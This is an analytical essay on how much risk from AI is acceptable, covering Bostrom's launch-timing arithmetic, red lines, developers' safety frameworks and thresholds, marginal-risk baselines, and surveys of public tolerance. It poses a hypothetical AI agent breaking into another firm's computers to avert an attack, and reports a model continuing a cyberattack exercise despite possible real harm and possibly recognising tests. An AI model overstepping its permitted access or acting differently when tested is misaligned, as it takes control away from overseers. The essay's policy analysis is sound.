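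There is still a case for reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that at the usual American value of a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of his scenarios, it is justified to spend at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

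### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk a subject of study, so it surprised many readers when he made a case for accepting a lot of it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than humans to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living for about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when

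(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises life expectancy:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
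|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If a launch has a 20% risk of failure and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have had an 80% chance of success, which reduces their chance of benefiting by 2 percentage points. There is therefore almost nothing to gain by waiting, and the best policy is to launch after eight months, when the risk is still about 19%.

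People's interests conflict in a way the averages don't show. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so she loses almost nothing by waiting. A patient with a 10% chance of dying loses 8 percentage points by waiting and gains 2. Bostrom recognises this, and argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least to lose.

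If people care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3% a year, his estimate of the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, there should be no delay. He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or never end.

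The calculation leaves out future people, which matters more than any of its other assumptions. At today's death rate, about six billion people would die during a 100-year delay. On Kent's rough count of 10¹⁷ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times as many. Bostrom says that he considers only people alive today. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that this view is correct or that it is the one he holds overall.

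In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom is not satisfied with such disclaimers and fears that policymakers will act on the numbers anyway. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he expects most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of humanity before anyone builds superintelligence.

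Haggstrom's point about consent seems right even if Bostrom's arithmetic is correct. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy still needs the patient's consent. People disagree about whether to launch the AI system, and a company that launches it makes that decision for all of them.

### Red lines

People who distrust all these estimates can set red lines, which ban a use or behaviour whatever its benefits. A regulator can then decide whether somebody crossed the line without estimating how likely harm was or how much good the use or behaviour did.

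The EU AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, or build face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools generally may not use AI to infer people's emotions. The Act also bans using only a personality profile to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and some kinds of "social scoring", in which people suffer unjustified treatment because of how they behaved elsewhere. These bans mainly protect individual rights, and none addresses extinction.

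The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, focuses more on catastrophe. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with ways to enforce them. Its suggested examples include letting AI control nuclear weapons, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that humans cannot shut down.

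A ban on a use is easier to keep than a ban on a behaviour. A government can decide never to connect an AI to its nuclear weapons, but a company cannot fully control what its chatbot does, so it can only make the chatbot very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Somebody then has to decide how unlikely is enough. A red line of this kind therefore needs a numerical limit, or a substitute such as the capability thresholds that some developers set for their models.

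### When crossing the line would prevent a greater harm

An absolute rule is hard to justify in cases where breaking it would do more good than harm. European lawmakers faced this problem when they banned the police from using live face recognition in public places, because the police might need it to find a kidnapped child. The EU AI Act therefore sets a strong presumption against its use rather than an absolute ban. It allows the technology for searches of that kind, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use first.

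Letting an AI system make the exceptions itself is riskier. Suppose a rule forbids AI systems to break into other people's computers. An AI agent guarding one company's network finds that an attacker is about to poison a city's water through another company's treatment plant, and it can stop the attack only by breaking into the plant's computers. If the agent is right about the situation, most people would want it to break in.

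A strict rule against breaking in may still be better overall. Suppose that AI agents around the world meet ten real emergencies like this in a year, and that breaking in would save 100 lives each time. They also mistake 1,000 other situations for emergencies, sometimes through honest error and sometimes because someone has tricked them, and breaking in then causes two deaths on average. Letting agents make exceptions saves 1,000 lives but causes 2,000 deaths, so the strict rule is better, even though it gives the wrong result in every real emergency. If the agents improved until they made fewer than 500 such mistakes a year, allowing exceptions would be better. This defence of the red line therefore depends on how often AI systems are wrong, and it may fail as they improve.

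The case against allowing an exception is much stronger when the supposed harm is extinction, even though that is where an exception looks most tempting. An agent that added up expected deaths would value a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people at 8,000 lives. Anyone who could convince it that a story about the end of the world was even slightly plausible could then talk it into almost anything. It would be safer for the agent to raise the alarm and leave the decision to a person with the authority to make it, as the police have to do with face recognition. Sometimes that person will not answer in time, and people the agent could have saved will die.

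## Limits that AI developers set for themselves

No major government has set a numerical limit on the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so the companies that build the most capable models decide for themselves how much risk to accept. They do this mostly in safety frameworks, documents that describe the dangers a company watches for and what it will do if a model becomes able to cause them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable".

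### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer has extra duties. Companies can measure compute easily and predict it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

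A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. An example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an online post by someone who helped devise these policies in 2023, describes the original idea as a rule that it isn't safe to train a model with ability X unless precautions Y are in place. Developers can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. But the risk also depends on how many people want a biological weapon, whether they can access the model, and how well prepared everyone else is.

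A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself, like the limits that aviation and nuclear regulators set. Of the limits AI developers set for themselves, it is the closest to what people care about and the hardest to check.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk threshold to work out where a capability threshold should be. With invented figures, the steps could look like this:

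1. **Set the risk threshold.** The company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic.
2. **Build a risk model**, which maps the steps between the AI and the harm. Suppose that ten groups a year try to cause an epidemic. Each has to get through four stages, with a 10% chance of success at each, so it succeeds overall 1 time in 10,000. Without AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic is then about 10 in 10,000.
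3. **Find the ability that uses up the allowance.** If the AI raises every group's chance at one stage from 10% to 11%, the yearly chance rises to 11 in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore an 11% success rate at that stage.
4. **Choose safeguards for models above the threshold.** An AI that doubled the chance at one stage to 20% would add 10 in 10,000, which is ten times too much. Safeguards that kept nine groups out of ten from using it would bring the added risk back to the limit.

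The result depends heavily on the guesses in the risk model. If 100 groups try each year instead of ten, the capability threshold falls from 11% to 10.1%. Testing is also hard. A trial would need about 15,000 volunteers with the AI and 15,000 without it to distinguish 11% from 10% reliably.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely the harm was. They pointed out that this can make a capability threshold stricter than it needs to be.

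### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

According to Koessler and colleagues, risk thresholds have advantages besides making it harder for a company to excuse a risk afterwards. Companies can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in one unit, such as expected deaths, which helps them avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting the other. A regulator who sets only the acceptable risk, instead of writing today's safeguards into law, also leaves companies free to invent better ones.

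The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the information needed is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the estimate to different assessors, so that no single assessor controls the total and companies find it harder to produce conveniently low estimates. One assessor might judge how likely a group is to acquire a pathogen, and another how likely the group is to release it.

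General-purpose AI also has so many uses that no company can foresee all the consequences or take responsibility for them. Someone has to decide which harms count, how much a life is worth and how cautious to be. Copying another industry's limits does not avoid these choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Their reply to this objection is good: companies already make such choices whenever they release a model, without stating them.

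Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose risk estimate exceeded the threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop. It could keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax based on its own risk estimates, if the capability was very beneficial or the estimates seemed unreliable.

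This is reasonable while the estimates are so rough, but it gives up much of the advantage of committing in advance, because a company that dislikes an estimate can nearly always find grounds for calling it unreliable. Koessler and colleagues mention that a regulator could have a veto when an estimate exceeds the threshold, which would preserve more of that advantage.

Three companies had published capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote, and twelve had published frameworks by late 2025. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The US government dropped its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that contained it. Risk thresholds have made much less progress than frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers still mostly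 use capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

### Commitment 4 of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than most rules in making companies explain what risk they accept. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 4, a company that signs has to do three things:

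1. It writes down its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and justifies them. For weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the criteria must be measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company may add estimates of risk but doesn't have to.
2. It compares the model with these criteria, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, for later improvements and for safeguards that people manage to get around. In the epidemic example, the company might act at 10.5% instead of 11%.
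3. It proceeds only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it has to take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

The company decides this itself. The EU's AI Office receives the company's framework and can question its reasoning, but the Code sets no figure for the company to meet. Commitment 4 therefore has much the same gap as Article 9 of the AI Act, but the company must at least write down its answer before it knows how the model will perform.

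### How the published frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave 0% for a criterion that a framework did not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. They marked down phrases like "we may consider".

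| | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within an area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. The weights affect the ranking. If the governance area were excluded, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%.

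Companies did especially badly at defining a risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest scored below 10%. Stelling and colleagues wanted something like "less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage". OpenAI partly did this by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not give the probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and covered misuse but not loss of control.

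Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Only Google DeepMind scored higher, getting 10% for mentioning research and industry forums, though neither is a way of asking the public.

These scores rate written promises, so a careless company that promises a lot can outscore a careful one that publishes little. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. But these problems don't easily explain the low scores for risk tolerance, because a company that has decided how much risk it will accept could write the figure down, and no company has done so.

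### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic announced a third version that dropped the promise to keep this commitment regardless of what other companies did (Anthropic, 2026).

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, one threshold concerns models that could replace the few hundred experts able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers secure such models against theft by even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on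 detecting the threat. Anthropic writes that it cannot unilaterally commit to the industry-wide recommendations.

| | Version | Who makes the final decision | How rivals' models can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | As a reason to proceed, with extra approval if it plays a major role |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Company leadership, though a board committee can reverse it | In judging whether its own safeguards are adequate |
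| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | An unnamed "governance function" | A small added risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision made its framework vaguer in several places, according to Stelling and colleagues. The previous version named three councils that would review decisions. It also defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". OpenAI dropped an earlier commitment to a team that would look for new kinds of risk.

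xAI made the most suspicious change. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but setting limits in advance is supposed to prevent developers from dropping them after a model exceeds them.

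Anthropic has been more open about its changes, publishing marked-up copies that show what each recent revision altered (Anthropic, 2026). But the policy had five versions between February and July 2026, so it is hard to treat any of them as a lasting commitment.

Companies also judge their own models against these frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses Claude Mythos 5, among other models. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It describes severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as "very unlikely", and the company as "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it.

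These words leave the level of risk unclear. Suppose "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would work. If "very unlikely" means a 1 in 50 chance that such misalignment exists, the chance that it exists and the safeguards would fail against it is 1 in 125. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the combined chance is 1 in 2,500. Both readings fit the wording, and they differ by a factor of 20. Anthropic lists ways in which it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In an edited replay of a cyberattack exercise, Mythos 5 kept attacking after acknowledging that the harm might be real. That does not refute a low estimate of catastrophic risk, but it is a good reason to want a numerical estimate that outsiders can check.

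### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. A baseline is necessary for dangers that are older than AI. Criminals broke into computers long before chatbots existed, so it would be wrong to attribute every cyberattack to a model. Koessler and colleagues would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

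*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers compare their models with different baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier time, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If the baseline is another model, it rises with every release.

Suppose that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% without AI. Several companies take turns releasing models, one a month, and each company accepts a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over its rivals' latest:

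| Models released | Yearly risk | Added by the latest model | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.01 percentage points | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 0.21% | 0.02 percentage points | 2.1 times |
| 16 | 0.46% | 0.04 percentage points | 4.6 times |
| 24 | 0.98% | 0.09 percentage points | 9.8 times |

After two years the risk is nearly ten times what it was, although every company kept to its limit. An absolute limit of 0.01 percentage points per model would slow the growth, but the total risk would still reach 0.34%. To stop the growth, the companies need a fixed baseline. If they agreed that the total must stay below 0.15%, they would have to reject the fifth model.

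The hospital could make the same mistake with its scans. If it accepted any cheaper AI that missed at most 5% more cancers than the one it replaced, the yearly misses could rise from 80 to 102 after five replacements, which is more than the 100 that the human readers missed.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide existing risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% with neither of two similar models on the market, 1% with only one and 1.05% with both. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. Yet the two models together add 0.95 points, while the companies' figures total only 0.1.

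The companies' best argument for using marginal risk relies on the same reasoning, that a company withdrawing alone would achieve very little. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

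This argument is sound if rivals would go ahead whatever the company did, but rivals are racing partly to keep up with a leading company's releases. Koessler and colleagues worry that if each company counts its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic sets some limits on its use of the marginal risk argument. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also describe how it compares with competitors and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk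 is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre where Koessler and colleagues worked, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The second concern would be justified if a company copied the weaker commitments without also publishing risk reports.

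### Whether a private company may set the limit

Hardly anyone objects when a company holds itself to a stricter limit than the law does, but people disagree about whether it should also decide how much danger others have to live with. Some risks can be avoided, as when a patient is able to ask for a human to read her scan, but she can't opt out of an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to set such limits and better incentives, because a company does not bear all the harm its models might do. If the people who bear a risk should have the final say about it, as HSE held for nuclear power, the near-zero scores for public input are a serious failing.

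The usual defence of letting developers set their own limits is that somebody has to choose a limit while governments have not, and that developers know their models best. Anthropic does not present this as a good permanent arrangement. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

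The defence is a good reason for companies to have limits in the meantime, but not for treating risks below those limits as acceptable. Although developers' knowledge of their models helps them measure a risk, in Starr's view society should still decide how much to tolerate.

Commercial pressure makes the question harder to put off. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that a statement highlighting the company's risk-taking appeared the day before and now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led the statement. Shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, but they would receive much of the profit from taking the risk.

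Eleven days after the share sale, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

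Defenders of self-regulation can fairly point out that no regulator ordered this pause and that it will probably cost the company money. But the company will decide when the pause ends, and no one outside can check a standard like "satisfied". If Anthropic resumes in January and the people exposed to the risk think it should have waited, its policy gives them no say.

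## What people say they will accept

Few people exposed to AI failures have had a say in the limits companies set. Since the 1960s, researchers have been trying to find out what risks people would accept, either by studying how they behave or by asking them.

### Behaviour and questionnaires

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred how much risk people accept from their behaviour, using accident records. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits. He found that, for the same benefit, people put up with about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from ones imposed on them. By that ratio, if passengers who chose a self-driving car would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in it, pedestrians who benefited equally would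 accept only about 1 in 10 million.

Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr used the same kind of reasoning to recommend an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, because people accept about that much risk in daily life. But a commuter who drives on a dangerous road because there is no bus may not find the risk acceptable. Accident records also provide very little evidence about a technology that hardly anyone has used yet.

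Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people in Oregon, recruited through a civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. They thought many existing risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. Their answers depended on how many people a danger killed, but also on how much they dreaded it and how unfamiliar it was. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on almost every characteristic that worried them. These results suggest that people would be stricter about AI than about older technologies with the same death rate, at least while AI is new to them.

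### Whether people are stricter with machines

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 Americans in total, of how safe self-driving cars would have to be for people to accept them. In the first, 1,745 people imagined taking a ride with Uber or Lyft, half in a self-driving car and half with a human driver whose safety record the company had measured. They said how much safer than the average driver the car or the person would have to be for them to take the ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

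The participants also rated their own driving. The median answer was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This could be true of most drivers if a small minority caused most accidents. If a tenth of drivers caused 70% of accidents, for example, the others would average a third of the overall accident rate. In the second study, 896 people estimated what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, which rules out this explanation because half of all drivers cannot be in the top quarter.

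People who rated their own driving highly wanted safer self-driving cars, which makes sense if they would otherwise drive themselves. But participants were also stricter with machines than with other people. In the third study, the 1,925 participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves about 12 percentage points lower and became less demanding of human drivers, but what they wanted from self-driving cars did not detectably change.

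The third study took place in May 2018, two months after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and people may answer differently now that they can ride in driverless taxis. Shariff and colleagues warn that the answers were hypothetical. The studies also asked when people would *ride* in such a car. Someone who would never ride in one may not object to other people doing so, so the answers are a better guide for a company looking for customers than for a regulator deciding what to allow.

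The evidence from radiology is much thinner, though people often cite it. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital department in Copenhagen whose new AI for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis got its first patient wrong. At a morning meeting, the team asked colleagues, including secretaries, what error rates they would accept from humans and AI in this task. The 44 who answered accepted, on average, 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

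The researchers left out a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% for humans and 80% for AI. By a rough calculation from the published figures, including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points and raise the probability of a gap that large arising by chance from 0.2% to about 7%. In an earlier test, the AI was wrong 13% of the time, which is above the limit that staff set for it. Human readers are wrong 10% to 14% of the time on a similar task, so they would also exceed that limit.

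Patients seem divided. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. They felt that people naturally make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to make none. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, people in focus groups welcomed the prospect of fewer human errors but worried about biased training data. They valued faster readings only if patients benefited, for example through shorter waits.

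*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, published in January 2026, found hardly any double standard. Patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared far more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. Whether the checker was human made almost no difference to them. Several patients commented that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings as a whole did not support this.

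The way researchers put the question may explain part of the disagreement. People asked how many mistakes an AI may make can demand very few without giving anything up, but when they rank complete arrangements, they have to give something up to have a human decide. The eye patients mostly would not give up accuracy for that.

Holding AI to a stricter limit than humans can harm patients. The Danish staff allowed the AI about 60% of the errors they allowed humans. A hospital that used this ratio would reject an AI that misses 80 cancers a year where its human readers miss 100, and 20 more patients would go undiagnosed. The stricter limit might still be right if there were a good reason for it. Two of the Swedish women suggested that an AI's mistakes can be systematic, while a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. "To err is human" is a weaker reason, because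 a missed tumour is just as dangerous whether a person or an AI missed it.

### The British workshops on "careful and competent" driving

Most of these studies asked people for an answer without first teaching them much about the subject. Deliberative research gives participants information and time to discuss it. The British government commissioned such a study on whether self-driving cars should have to match a "careful and competent" driver, the standard in its 2024 law. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately.

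The participants watched a video about self-driving cars and questioned an expert. They saw figures for deaths and serious injuries on British roads, and a graph that ran from dangerous driving through average driving to careful and competent driving. They also discussed what a careful driver would do in various situations and sorted cards describing kinds of safety evidence. Before and after the workshops, they answered a survey on whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of automated vehicles:

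| | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

Most participants found the average driver an unacceptable standard, and they accepted the benchmark only when it was clear that it meant something better. One non-driver in Norfolk said, "We're trying to improve safety". Many still found the phrase vague and wanted a list of concrete, measurable behaviours. They thought the government should set the standard, and nobody suggested that companies should. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world accident data.

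The change from 38% to 73% is less impressive than it looks, because the participants did not agree on what they were approving. One thought half of all drivers were "careful and competent", while others applied the phrase only to the top 5%. The graph, which presented the benchmark as a "golden standard", seems to have persuaded some doubters. The government can't assume that the same people would approve a standard that any sober, attentive driver meets. The 84 participants were also not a representative sample, as the Department for Transport acknowledges.

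The finding that people reject the average driver as the standard seems more reliable, because people in different places gave similar reasons for it. But one group of non-drivers in Leicester made a good counterargument. People are somewhat lenient with human drivers, since it would be unfair to ban everyone from driving after one accident, and the group thought automated cars should get the same chance.

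### The survey of national security professionals

Researchers have also asked about much larger risks. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 American national security professionals answered more than 70 questions between April and July 2026. Most were current or former officials, including retired generals. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

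*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey in which 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that killed at least 10 million people. Asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of American leadership in AI, about 35% set the limit below 1% and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

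The press release's most prominent finding was that 61% put the probability of catastrophe at or above their own limit. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, and fewer than a third of the whole sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, which doesn't show that the risk exceeded their limit. Someone who chose 1% to 5% twice might expect a 2% risk and accept 4%. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk was too high.

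The 56 were not a random sample of American national security professionals, and even if they had been, the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 73%. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks and their suggestions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that those who replied may be unusually interested in AI risk. The funder's views are another reason for caution, though the researchers disclosed the funding and published these limitations.

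The two questions also measure slightly different things, since the first is about a catastrophe caused by any AI and the second is about the risk of pursuing American leadership. Suppose an official puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the United States leads and 9% if China does. She may think 10% is far too high and still see little reason for her country to stop, because stopping would lower the risk by only one percentage point.

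The press release shows how easily such numbers can change meaning when they are repeated. The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. In the press release, this became "33% expected that scenario to occur", which would mean that a third of respondents expected it.

The respondents agreed much more about specific prohibitions than about numbers. Some 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% said that AI should not independently start military actions that could lead to war between states.

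### From survey answers to a standard

A regulator who wanted to set a limit from findings like these would have to accept several steps:

1. The people who bear a risk should have the final say on how much of it is tolerable.
2. Their answers to a survey show how much they would accept.
3. If they would accept a risk, it is acceptable.
4. The limit should therefore be the level of risk that the survey finds people would accept.

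The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

The direction of opinion was much steadier. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Wording therefore matters more to a regulator who wants a number than to one who wants to know whether people favour rules at all.

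People also find small probabilities hard to judge. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the accepted probabilities of the same accident differed by a factor of 100,000. In the British workshops, the road casualty figures mostly confirmed what people already believed. Those who thought well of drivers found the figures proportionate to the amount of driving, while others found them high. A national security official who would accept a 5% chance of 10 million deaths is accepting 500,000 deaths on average, and might have answered differently if the question had included that figure.

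It can be hard to tell whether a survey answer reflects a mistake about probability or a value. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that fails 2% of the time to one that fails 1% of the time but has a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Among 10,000 people, the first leaves 200 unprotected, while the second leaves 100 unprotected and harms one. Some people may choose the first because they think it much worse to be harmed by something meant to protect them, even though the choice looks like bad arithmetic. Correcting their answers would remove the opinion that the survey was meant to find.

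Many people answer without knowing much about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 24% had heard little or nothing about it. Most of the respondents had answered the same questions four months earlier. The correlation between their earlier and later answers was between 0.55 and 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. These figures are no reason to dismiss the answers as random, because the highest was for how often people used AI, which is a matter of fact and can really change in four months. Expectations about AI's effect on the country were almost as steady, at 0.64. However, the British results suggest that many answers would change if people learned more.

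The third step fails even if every answer is well informed. Suppose the hospital's patients voted on the AI that doubles the minority's risk of a missed cancer, and each chose whatever was safer for them. 90% would vote for the AI and 10% against. The vote would accurately reflect what patients accept, but the minority would still have the same complaint. Taebi describes this gap between people accepting a technology and the technology being ethically acceptable.

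The choice of respondents matters for the same reason. The Danish survey asked hospital staff, not patients, and the American one asked security professionals, although a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Neither survey can show what the people who bear the risk would accept, so they don't satisfy the first step either.

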